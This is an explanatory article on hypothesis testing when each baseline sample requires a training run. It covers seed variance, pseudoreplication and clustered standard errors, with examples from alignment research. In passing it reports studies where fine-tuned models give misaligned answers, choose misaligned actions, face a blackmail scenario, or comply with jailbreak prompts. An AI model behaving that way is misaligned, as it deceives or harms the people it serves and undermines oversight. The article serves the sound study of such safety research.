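# Hypothesis testing when every baseline sample costs a full training run

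## Why a single comparison can cost a full training run

Hypothesis testing is a set of statistical methods for judging whether an observed difference is larger than chance alone would usually produce. To apply them, a researcher needs to know how much results vary by chance, and usually learns this by collecting more observations, as when a pollster calls more voters. A researcher who studies how training shapes a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) often has to train another model for each new observation, which can cost anywhere from under a dollar to tens of thousands of dollars. Many comparisons therefore rest on a single model per condition.

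### Training stages and training interventions

Training sets a language model's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that make up the model. Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across a huge body of writing. Midtraining continues this process for a shorter time on better or longer documents. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations, pairs of preferred and rejected answers, or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

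Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Much of it works by training intervention, which means deliberately changing the data, the objective or the procedure and then measuring the effect. Some interventions add data. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests extra midtraining documents meant to limit the spread of misbehaviour that later reinforcement learning induces. Others remove data, as Tice, Radmard and colleagues did in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) when they filtered discussion of AI out of the pretraining text. An intervention can also rewrite data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, studies emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model to misbehave widely after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code. For twelve of their thirteen harmful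 datasets, they built a control with the same prompts but good answers. Other interventions change the reward. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos taught models to reason in Greek and compared reinforcement learning on checkable answers with a control that received random rewards.

### Why two models do not isolate an effect

A training recipe does not fully determine the model it produces. Training involves random choices, chiefly the starting values of new weights and the order of the examples, which the software generates from a number called the seed. A training run is one complete execution of the procedure and produces one model. A second run with a new seed produces a different model. If we train one model with the unchanged recipe and one with the intervention, the difference between their scores may therefore come partly from these random choices.

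For several weeks, Kirouane and Petrocheilos blamed flat benchmark scores on their training data, and they built five more datasets to fix the problem. Then they trained one configuration with three different seeds, changing nothing else, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had been interpreting until then.

In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained RoBERTa-large, a small and older language model, to detect false answers, and repeated the run 59 times with only the seed changed. Most runs scored about 0.97 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, but about one in five missed the required score, and several of those were near chance. Seeds can also affect the results of safety interventions. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, one set of documents kept misalignment near the floor in every reinforcement-learning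 seed, while every other set had at least one seed in which misalignment spread. For those other sets, the conclusion drawn from a single run may depend on the seed.

In symbols, write τ for the true effect of the intervention, and e₀ and e₁ for the chance deviations of the baseline run and the intervention run. The observed difference is

D = τ + (e₁ − e₀)

and a single value of D cannot reveal how much of it is τ. If each deviation has standard deviation σ (the seed SD) and the two are independent, the part in brackets has standard deviation √2 × σ, so the comparison is noisier than either score alone. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put σ at 4.4 points, admittedly from only three runs. The chance part of a one-against-one comparison would then have a standard deviation of about 6.2 points. The largest effect they had measured was 6.3.

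### A small example

Suppose a lab wants to know whether a data filter lowers the share of misaligned answers a model gives (the numbers here are invented). It trains one baseline model, which gives misaligned answers 18% of the time, and one model on filtered data, which gives them 12% of the time. The lab then trains the baseline twice more with new random seeds and gets 24% and 21%. Two of the baselines, 18% and 24%, differ by six percentage points, as much as the first baseline and the filtered model did, so the original gap is weak evidence that the filter works.

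An arm is all the runs that received the same training procedure, so this experiment has a baseline arm of three runs and an intervention arm of one. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the filter changes nothing about the outcome. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In the example the filtered run has the lowest score of the four. If the filter does nothing, "filtered" is merely a tag on one of four runs of what amounts to the same recipe, and the lowest score was equally likely to fall on any of them. The p-value is therefore 1/4, or 0.25. (It is not the probability that the filter is useless, which is a common misreading. That would also depend on how plausible the filter was to begin with.)

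"Does nothing" implies "equally likely" only if the runs are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the arm labels among them leaves their joint distribution unchanged under the null hypothesis. This is a reasonable assumption when all the runs use fresh seeds, the same code and the same hardware. It fails if the laboratory trained its baselines a year earlier with different software, or if it trained three filtered models and reported only the best.

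Many researchers call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. When the null hypothesis is true, this convention produces a significant result, called a false positive, at most one time in twenty. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size. The invented experiment has no power at the 0.05 level because, with three baselines and one filtered run, its p-value cannot fall below 0.25, even if the filtered model never misbehaved.

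To avoid low power, a researcher ordinarily picks the smallest effect worth detecting and a power (commonly 80% or 90%), computes the number of observations needed, and collects them. For their Greek models, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, at the 5% level with 90% power, they would have needed about 11 seeds per arm to detect their largest effect and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, since the required number grows with the inverse square of the effect. Their budget covered neither. They could have added test questions at little expense, but that would only have measured the existing models more precisely, without showing how another seed would have scored. So instead of choosing an effect size and computing the number of runs from it, researchers in this position have to start with the number of runs their budget allows and work out which effects they can detect.

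### What a run costs

Researchers count computing cost in GPU-hours, one graphics processor working for one hour. The H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, is a common unit. The cheap end of the range belongs to LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula:

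W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is an original weight matrix, which stays frozen. B and A are two thin matrices that training adjusts, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, B and A together have 262,144 trainable numbers, about 1.6% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

Such runs can be very short, and cheap enough that there is little excuse for doing only one. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment, reports 20 to 75 minutes per fine-tune on one H100-class chip. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a comparison of fine-tuning methods for spotting unsafe prompts, reports that the entire project, including pilots and follow-ups, took 109 GPU-hours and cost $88.60 on rented consumer chips, with ten seeds for some conditions.

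The compute needed for a run rises quickly with heavier training and more thorough testing. *PEFT-Arena* (2026) reports that a typical LoRA run on a model with 7 billion weights takes about 100 GPU-hours, including evaluations, and that a reinforcement-learning run of 200 steps takes about 200 GPU-hours. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100-hours for each pretraining run of a model with 6.9 billion weights.

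| GPU-hours for | 1 run | 3 runs | 8 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short LoRA fine-tune | 0.33–1.25 | 1–3.75 | 2.7–10 | 6.7–25 |
| LoRA on a 7B model, with evaluation | 100 | 300 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, 200 steps | 200 | 600 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Pretraining a 6.9B model | 20,000 | 60,000 | 160,000 | 400,000 |

These are totals over both arms, so eight runs means four per arm. At $2 per GPU-hour (a round figure for illustration), twenty short fine-tunes cost at most $50 and twenty pretraining runs cost $800,000. One pretraining run uses as many GPU-hours as 16,000 fine-tunes of 75 minutes each. A cluster of 64 chips needs about 13 days for one pretraining run and most of a year for twenty in succession. The largest models in commercial use are orders of magnitude bigger than 6.9 billion weights.

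The amount of training a comparison requires therefore depends heavily on where in training the intervention falls. A researcher testing a change to post-training can start from a model that somebody else has already pretrained, but one testing a change to the pretraining data from the first step onward must repeat pretraining and everything after it.

### How common single-run comparisons are

The broadest count comes from Choi and colleagues, who surveyed model cards, the pages on which publishers describe the models they release. In October 2026 they took the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, and examined the top 100 and a random 200 of the rest. Of the 296 models that had a card, three had cards that included results from more than one training run, and none of these was in the top 100. Two cards described the released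 model as the best of several seeds, a form of selection that breaks exchangeability. Model cards are not research papers, and their publishers may have no hypothesis to test, so the survey is good evidence about reporting habits but weaker evidence about experiments.

Research papers contain many examples, often with the reason stated. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations, and explain that more seeds and configurations would have required substantially more GPU compute and training time. Each run was a LoRA fine-tune, so the heavy compute use came from the breadth of the study. Three seeds would have meant 312 fine-tunes, each tested on a benchmark of 3,202 items. They also point out that their error intervals cover variation in the test items but not between seeds. The gaps in their ranking of models are therefore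 less certain than the intervals suggest.

*SHARD* (2026), which describes a safety fine-tuning method, reports that the compute budget did not allow retraining every model from multiple seeds. Instead, for two of the seven models, the team kept the trained add-on fixed and sampled its answers to 50 prompts five times. This measures randomness in answering, and the paper acknowledges that it does not replace retraining.

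The compute argument for using one seed is harder to dispute in pretraining. Tice and colleagues used one seed per model because of resource constraints, and a second seed for each of their four main base models would have added about 80,000 H100-hours. Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) also used one seed per configuration in *SPICE*, a method for pretraining across distant data centres. They cite other recent pretraining studies that do the same because of the compute required, and say they preferred to use their compute to tune each method's settings. That is reasonable, since a badly tuned baseline can be as misleading as a lucky seed. But tuning doesn't provide an estimate of the seed SD, so they had to take one from a related study that used four seeds.

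Single runs also appear in studies of tiny models. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) trained one GPT-2 small model (a 2019 design) per condition on each dataset. They take the strict view that one run per condition rules out formal statistical inference, so they report their results only descriptively.

Some teams do repeat their training runs. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, used three seeds for nearly every configuration in their main pretraining comparison, with models of up to 3.1 billion weights. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports two seeds per design for most of its web-text models with 1 billion weights and three for most of those with 7 billion. Even these studies did not repeat every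 run. Hu and colleagues did their longest run only once, and the other study trained only one 7-billion-weight model on data filtered to remove text about the programming language Rust.

Three seeds do not give much sensitivity either. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their 3.1-billion-weight models, tested them on commonsense questions, and estimated that with three seeds they could detect differences in accuracy of about 2 to 6 percentage points. Most of the differences they observed between variants and their controls were smaller.

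## Deciding what is claimed and what counts as one observation

How many runs a study needs depends on what it claims. Papers about training interventions make at least four kinds of claim, sometimes within one abstract:

1. These two models differ. Both already exist as files of weights, and the question is how they behave.
2. This training can produce behaviour X.
3. This intervention changes the outcome on average, over all the runs that the same recipe could have produced.
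4. This intervention has no effect large enough to care about.

For a claim about two existing models, chance in training is irrelevant. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, call a trained model an artifact and distinguish it from the procedure that made it. A company choosing which of two finished models to release is comparing artifacts, so the models that other seeds would have produced don't matter. The models' scores are still uncertain, because other prompts, or other answers to the same prompts, would have given somewhat different scores. More prompts and better analysis both reduce this uncertainty without another training run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting the two models' scores question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models and subtracting cancels that shared difficulty. Wang (2025),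 in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an ordinary comparison of two averages needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05. When the scores are paired by problem and several answers are averaged for each, 2 to 4 points are enough.

One run may also be enough to show that a kind of training can produce some behaviour, if models without that training almost never show it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on insecure code and, separately, on the same code framed as teaching material. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. Afterwards, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the teaching-material models 4.5% to 8.0%. So fine-tuning on this code can produce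 misaligned answers. These rates don't support the more interesting claim that insecure code does more harm without the teaching framing than with it. If anything, the teaching-material models gave misaligned answers more often.

"Almost never" is harder to establish when the baseline involves training. If one baseline run in ten showed the behaviour by chance, there would be a 73% chance that none of three baseline runs showed it. This problem did not arise for Nadaf, whose baseline was the fixed starting model. Saying that something "can" happen also leaves open how often it happens.

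Readers usually want to know the average effect across training runs, because anyone who adopts the method will train a new model and may get a different result. Estimating that average takes several runs in each arm. Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT, a language model from 2018, 25 times with different seeds and measured how closely its guesses about people's gender followed employment statistics for their occupations. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds, so a team with a single model could have started anywhere between those values. The researchers then trained each of the 25 models further on text with the gendered pronouns randomly swapped, and the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001).

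A claim of no effect is the hardest to support. A few noisy runs can easily show no significant difference even when the intervention works, so the result means little unless the researcher also states the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect the design would detect with a stated power (usually 80%). Hu and colleagues' sensitivity estimate for three seeds was roughly a minimum detectable effect, and smaller effects remain possible.

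### Pseudoreplication

The number of observations in a test of an intervention is the number of units of replication, meaning the things that independently received the intervention. In a training study these are the runs, so each run counts as one observation even if it yields thousands of scores.

Hurlbert (1984) named this error in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. In his example, an ecologist tests whether maple leaves decompose at different rates at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres in a lake by sinking eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significance test on the 16 bags is legitimate, but a significant result shows only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. In a training study, the depth corresponds to the arm, the spot to the run and the bags to the prompts. Hurlbert found the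 error in 48% of the ecological experiments he reviewed that used statistical tests. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, found it in 46% of 200 animal studies, and another 32% gave too little information to tell.

Lazic and colleagues set three conditions for genuine replication: the experimenter assigns units to treatments independently, applies the treatment to each unit independently, and keeps the units from influencing one another. Fresh seeds largely meet these conditions, but not fully. Lazic and colleagues give the example of caged animals that share a water bottle, so an accidental double dose reaches all of them. A corrupted data file would similarly affect every run in the intervention arm if they all used it, and no number of seeds would reveal the problem. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), which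 compares 16 configurations of small language models, notes that its configurations share data streams, so their errors may be correlated, which is a milder form of the same problem.

The unit also depends on how broad the claim is. Lazic and colleagues point out that comparing one inbred strain of mice with one outbred strain cannot show that outbred mice are smarter, however many mice of each strain are tested, because the hypothesis is about strains. Likewise, several runs on one set of documents can support a claim about that set, but a claim about documents of that kind in general needs several sets. *Measured or Real?* (2026) sensibly recommends naming the unit and the replicates before making any comparison. Its own units are training examples and benchmark questions, and its replicates are seeds or prompt wordings, which are averaged over. This choice is right for asking which examples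 are hard but would be wrong for testing an intervention.

### Answers, prompts and checkpoints

A study can overcount observations at several levels below the training run. The lowest is repeated answers to the same prompt. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), a study of reward training, each arm answered 8 task templates 20 times each, and raters scored 40 of the 160 outputs. The paper states that these are not 40 independent tasks and that its intervals ignore the grouping. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow, even for describing the specific models trained in the study.

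Different prompts can be related too, as when they are paraphrases of one question or concern the same passage of text. The usual remedy is a clustered standard error. (A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, such as an average score.) In Miller's version, with n scores s and average s̄,

SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum runs over all pairs of different scores from the same cluster, counted in both orders. If scores within a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the naive one. Nadaf treats all answers to one prompt cluster as a single unit. For one set of fine-tuned models this gives a misalignment rate of 27.7%, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%.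 If the 2,100 answers behind that figure had counted as independent, the interval would have run from about 26% to 30%.

Checkpoints, the intermediate models saved during a run, form another layer. Wang compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software-repair tasks. With one answer per task, the difference between the runs was 1.7 times its standard error. Averaging each task's score over five consecutive checkpoints raised this ratio to 3.5. Averaging is a good way to find out whether these two runs have diverged, but the sample is still only two runs, because all five checkpoints of a run share its data order and other chance events. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* accounts for this kind of dependence. It starts 312 further runs from checkpoints of only 27 source runs, and its statistical model gives each source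 run its own offset, so that runs from the same source are not treated as independent.

The same correction is in principle right one level up, with the run as the cluster, but it fails when there is only one run per arm. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) concludes that researchers should cluster when whole groups, not individuals, receive the treatment, and a training intervention applies to all of a model's answers at once. *Panel Data with Unknown Clusters* (2021) derives the reason, which is that when whole clusters are treated, the error of the estimate contains a term that averages over clusters only. With one run per arm, each arm has a single cluster, so there is nothing to average. Miller's formula then returns almost zero, because deviations from an average sum to zero within a single cluster, and an analyst could mistake this for near-perfect precision.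 Lazic and colleagues state that no multilevel model can repair the wrong choice of replicate after the experiment is over.

### Why more prompts never shrink the run term

The layers fit into one equation:

outcome = arm effect + run effect + prompt effect + sampling noise

The arm effect is what the researcher wants to know. The run effect is the chance deviation written earlier as e₀ or e₁, with seed SD σ, and it enters every score that the model gets. Prompt effects reflect how hard each prompt is, and sampling noise is the randomness of individual answers. Suppose each arm has one run and both models answer the same Q prompts. The variance of the observed difference D is then

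Var(D) = 2σ² + v/Q

where v is the variance, from prompt to prompt, of the gap between the two models' scores. It includes the sampling noise, and it leaves out any difficulty that both models share. More prompts shrink v/Q and leave 2σ² alone. With R runs per arm, the run term becomes 2σ²/R.

In an example with invented but plausible values, the seed SD is 4 percentage points, the prompt-to-prompt SD is 40 points (so v = 1,600), and the intervention has no effect.

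| Prompts | Standard error counting prompts only | Actual standard error | Chance of a "significant" result at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 89% |

A prompt-level analysis finds an effect of this useless intervention more often as the test gets larger. These results are mostly correct as statements about the two models, which do differ, but it is a mistake to attribute the difference to the intervention. Four runs per arm with 1,000 prompts each would reduce the actual standard error to about 3.1 with 8,000 scored answers, compared with the 20,000 used in the bottom row.

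Collecting more answers to each question also reduces variance only up to a limit. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, four answers per question halve the variance of a model's score, but no number of answers can remove more than two-thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

Even with many runs, a small test can leave a result uncertain. Sellam and colleagues also compared two ways of training on pronoun-swapped text, using 25 seeds for each and a test covering 60 occupations. The p-value was 0.005 when they accounted only for variation across seeds, 0.053 when they accounted only for variation across occupations, and 0.132 when they accounted for both.

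### A significant result that fresh seeds erased

Hoque and Hossain (2026) encountered this problem with real models in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*. Their system takes an image and picks which of three statements about it is true. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on training sets of different sizes, always with seed 42, and scored it on 1,000 test items. Going from 2,000 to 2,348 training examples cut the error rate from 4.9% to 3.9%. They computed a 95% interval for the change by resampling test items, and it ran from −2.0 to −0.1 points, excluding zero. They then repeated the training on the same training sets with three new seeds.

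| Seed | Error, 2,000 examples | Error, 2,348 examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (original) | 4.9% | 3.9% | −1.0 |
| 13 | 3.9% | 4.3% | +0.4 |
| 73 | 3.9% | 4.1% | +0.2 |
| 101 | 4.1% | 3.7% | −0.4 |

The improvement disappeared. The original run on 2,000 examples had the highest error of all 16 fine-tuned models in the study, so the apparent benefit of more data came largely from comparing against an unlucky run. Hoque and Hossain rightly conclude that "single-seed significance is not replicability", though the interval was valid for comparing the two models.

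They note that three seeds can rule out only large effects, and they don't claim to have shown that the extra data has no effect. An ordinary t interval on the six fresh runs in the table (a calculation added here) goes from about −0.5 to +0.6 points, so a full-point improvement is doubtful but a half-point improvement is still possible.

Their larger finding still held. All 16 fine-tuned models had error rates between 3.5% and 4.9%, lower than the 6.2% of the best system that relied on prompting alone.

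### What one run per arm established about alignment pretraining

Tice and colleagues asked whether text about AI in the pretraining data affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant. Each of their 4,174 test questions describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. They generated synthetic documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which they had drawn from articles and similar sources. For the other 1,503, drawn from textbook material, they generated none, so these show whether an effect generalises. Their four main models, each from one run, chose the misaligned action at these rates:

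| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered (baseline) | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The error bars in the paper are standard errors over eight prompt formats, which combine four small variations in wording with two orders of the answer options. They show how much a rate depends on the format, but they don't measure the run effect, because all eight formats went to the same model. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources for more seeds and write that they account for variance through the different phrasings and through results from checkpoints during midtraining. Both of these capture variation within a run. They also cite research that found training dynamics to be stable across seeds, but whether that justifies single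 runs depends on how much identical runs differ in the outcome being measured.

The results are solid evidence about these four models. Even the 6-point gap between 45% and 51% is over four times its standard error if the article questions count as independent. Questions from the same source text are probably related, though, which would make the true ratio lower. The study also shows that adding documents about aligned AI can produce a model of this size that rarely picks the misaligned action. The other three models each picked it at least 22% of the time on both sets of questions.

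The evidence for an average effect is stronger where the gap is larger. The seed SD would have to be very large to produce a 36-point drop by chance. Tice and colleagues also informally replicated the drop by adding the aligned documents to filtered data, to midtraining only, and to a short final stretch of training, and misalignment fell each time. These runs are not strict replicates, since the recipes differ and some of the models share a pretraining checkpoint with the baseline, but one lucky seed could hardly explain them all. The 14-point effect of filtering is less secure, and the evidence for the 6-point effect of the misaligned documents is weak. That effect was absent on the textbook questions, and after post-training the model with misaligned documents had a lower misalignment rate than the baseline. The baseline's pretraining also came from an earlier project, so any difference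 in software or hardware between the two projects is mixed in with every comparison to the baseline.

Comparing two models gives little support to a claim of no effect. If both score 40% on the textbook questions, that does not show that the harm from misaligned documents fails to generalise, because a chance difference between seeds could have cancelled a real effect. The same problem weakens the paper's conclusion that its method lowers average performance on general benchmarks by at most 4 points.

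### OpenAI's follow-up

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* applied the idea to a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The team midtrained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, midtrained another on the same number about misaligned AI, and left a third without midtraining. All three then received the same reasoning post-training, without safety training. The post describes "three separate runs", which means one run per arm, not three seeds.

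On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models came out in the expected order, with smaller gaps than in the original study. If the three runs differed only by chance, they would fall into the predicted order one time in six, so the order alone is modest evidence. The evidence is stronger when taken together with the original study, which found the same pattern in a different, less capable model.

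The pattern weakened on tests that were less like the training documents. On most chat tests, the model trained on aligned documents and the model trained on misaligned documents scored about the same. The two exceptions were a blackmail scenario, where the model trained on aligned documents did better, and a benchmark of concern for human well-being, where the model trained on misaligned documents did better. On agentic tests, the averages of the three models did not differ significantly.

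OpenAI calls these results early and negative, and mostly limits its conclusions to "this model", which is the most that one run per arm can support. Midtraining on these documents did not give this model a clear advantage in realistic tests. The results don't rule out an effect large enough to matter, because the post states no minimum detectable effect and has no repeated runs from which to calculate one. An unlucky run could have hidden a moderate benefit. OpenAI suggests that the surprising results may arise because documents about misalignment make the subject more salient to the model and so help it learn good behaviour later, but a difference between seeds could produce the same reversal.

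Research since then has not settled whether such effects survive different kinds of post-training, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. In one study it cites, training on documents about a model's constitution (a written statement of its intended values) improved behaviour on agentic tests, and the gains could persist through reinforcement learning. In another, the effects were weaker when the model had to resist active pressure. The studies used different documents, models and tests, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Where a study has only one run per arm, the seed could also explain it.

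## How much identical training runs differ

Judging whether a gap between two single runs is more than noise requires σ, the standard deviation across seeds, and few teams have the budget to measure it for their own recipe. Several groups have measured the spread by training one recipe repeatedly, mostly with small models. It was a fraction of a point on some benchmarks and several points on some safety scores.

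### Loss and capability scores

Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better), is the most repeatable outcome. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 300 million weights to separate two sources of chance, the starting weights and the order of the data. The seed SD was 0.0082 across five runs that varied both, 0.0076 across five that varied only the starting weights, and 0.0072 across five that varied only the data order. These figures are small next to the improvements the paper studies. For example, combining the outputs of many models gave an estimated loss 0.09 lower than enlarging a single model did.

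If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add, and varying both would give an SD of about 0.0105. The measured value is lower, but five runs are too few to rule out that the variances add. Kim and colleagues connect the result to earlier findings that a small disturbance is enough to cause most of the final variation. So a researcher who fixes the data order and varies only the starting weights shouldn't expect much less noise.

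At a larger scale, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens (word fragments). All ten saw the same data in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. Some of their results, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Seed SD | 95% sampling margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
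| HellaSwag (completing everyday scenes) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | ±0.93 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | ±0.72 |
| MMLU, reworded | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | ±0.79 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | ±3.98 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | ±8.30 |

The seed SDs are averages over 21 checkpoints. At the final checkpoint, HumanEval's seed SD is 1.75. Tests with fewer questions have larger seed SDs, partly because each borderline question counts for more. These models were barely better than guessing on standard MMLU, which scores the letter of each answer. Scoring the text of the answer instead cut the seed SD by more than half.

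Madaan and colleagues also recommend continuous scores, such as the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. On HumanEval, using a continuous score raised the ratio of the average score to its SD from about 7 to 124. But that ratio can be high even if the score responds weakly to an intervention, so the effect of an intervention divided by the seed SD is more useful.

A 95% margin is about two standard errors, so the margins in the table must be halved before comparison with the seed SDs. After halving, uncertainty from the choice of questions still exceeds the spread between seeds in four of the five rows. The exception is standard MMLU, with a standard error of about 0.37 and a seed SD of 0.57. The other four rows support comparing capabilities from single runs, but less strongly when both models answer the same questions, because pairing reduces only the uncertainty from the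 choice of questions.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied smaller models with more variety: ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was broadly consistent within each size. They looked for outliers by flagging any run whose final accuracy on one of four tests was more than two SDs from the average for its size. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at 410 million weights, and these were also the only runs with loss spikes (sudden jumps in loss during training). Two in fifty is reassuring, but a team that trained a single model at the largest size would have had a one-in-five chance of drawing an outlier. At least a loss spike is visible within a single run, so that team could have checked for it.

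Runs with similar accuracy can answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It settled at about 0.5. Their measures of gender bias also varied widely. They attribute this more to small or poorly built tests than to real differences in bias.

A few runs are convincing when the effect of a data change is several times the seed SD. *ReScraper* (2026), which describes a method for cleaning web text, pretrained five models on its own corpus and five on a rival one. Their combined benchmark scores averaged 0.154 and 0.142 respectively, with seed SDs just under 0.004, and the worst run on the ReScraper corpus beat the best run on the rival corpus. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared three ways of selecting data in four settings, with three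 seeds each. No seed SD exceeded 0.66 points, and the same method came first with every seed.

Capability scores are not always this steady. The 7.7-point spread that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found between three fine-tuning seeds was in accuracy. The lowest-scoring run answered 36% of logic questions correctly, against 54% and 56% for the other two, and failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of items, against 3% and 10%. Yet all three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, as intended, so the runs were nearly identical on that outcome despite their differences in accuracy.

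### Safety outcomes

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed measurement of seed variance in a safety outcome. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get a model to comply with a harmful request. The researchers took base models from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on different datasets, using 25 data recipes with three pretraining seeds each. They gave every base model the same safety post-training with two seeds, which produced 150 models with 1 billion weights each. Each model answered each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that are not refusals.

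They split the variance in average vulnerability between models into three parts:

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

About half the variance thus came from chance in training, but the intervals are wide, so the recipe's share could be much smaller or larger. Even the post-training seed, which only set the order of the examples, accounted for roughly a fifth.

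A single model's average vulnerability estimated its recipe's long-run average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. The recipes' averages had an SD of 3.5 points, so chance variation was about as large as the differences a researcher would want to detect. When true and chance gaps are typically the same size, comparing one model from each of two recipes should rank the recipes in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Chang and colleagues found the wrong order in 23.4% of such comparisons, judged against the averages of all six models per recipe. Training three base models per recipe, with one post-training seed each, would cut the standard error to 1.99 points.

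The run has an even larger effect on which prompts succeed. The researchers correlated vulnerability prompt by prompt between pairs of models, correcting for the limited number of answers. The correlation was 0.984 for models that shared a pretraining run but had different post-training seeds, 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models trained on different data recipes. Repeating a run from its own seed barely raised the correlation, which matters for pairing runs. The best of 91 attack templates on one model stayed the best after a new post-training seed in 67% of pairs, but after a new pretraining run in only 27%. Even when one template led another by 10 to 20 points, a second pretraining run on the same data reversed their order a quarter of the time.

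A result about one scenario or attack, such as the blackmail result in OpenAI's midtraining comparison, probably needs more training runs than a result averaged over thousands of prompts.

All of these models have 1 billion weights and share one family of training procedures. The researchers stayed at this size because of cost, noting that each of the ten 7-billion-weight runs by Madaan and colleagues took about 15,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip than the H100. The automatic judge also missed many refusals. It put average vulnerability at 53%, which an audit lowered to 28%. A smaller check with human labels still found that models from the same pretraining run agreed more closely.

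Changing only the fine-tuning seed can also move safety scores. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and counted how often each model fulfilled 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the rate ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds, although some of this spread came from randomness in the answers. Fine-tuning still raised the rate substantially in every case, so one run would have been enough to show the direction of the effect, but not to compare two mitigations that differ by five points.

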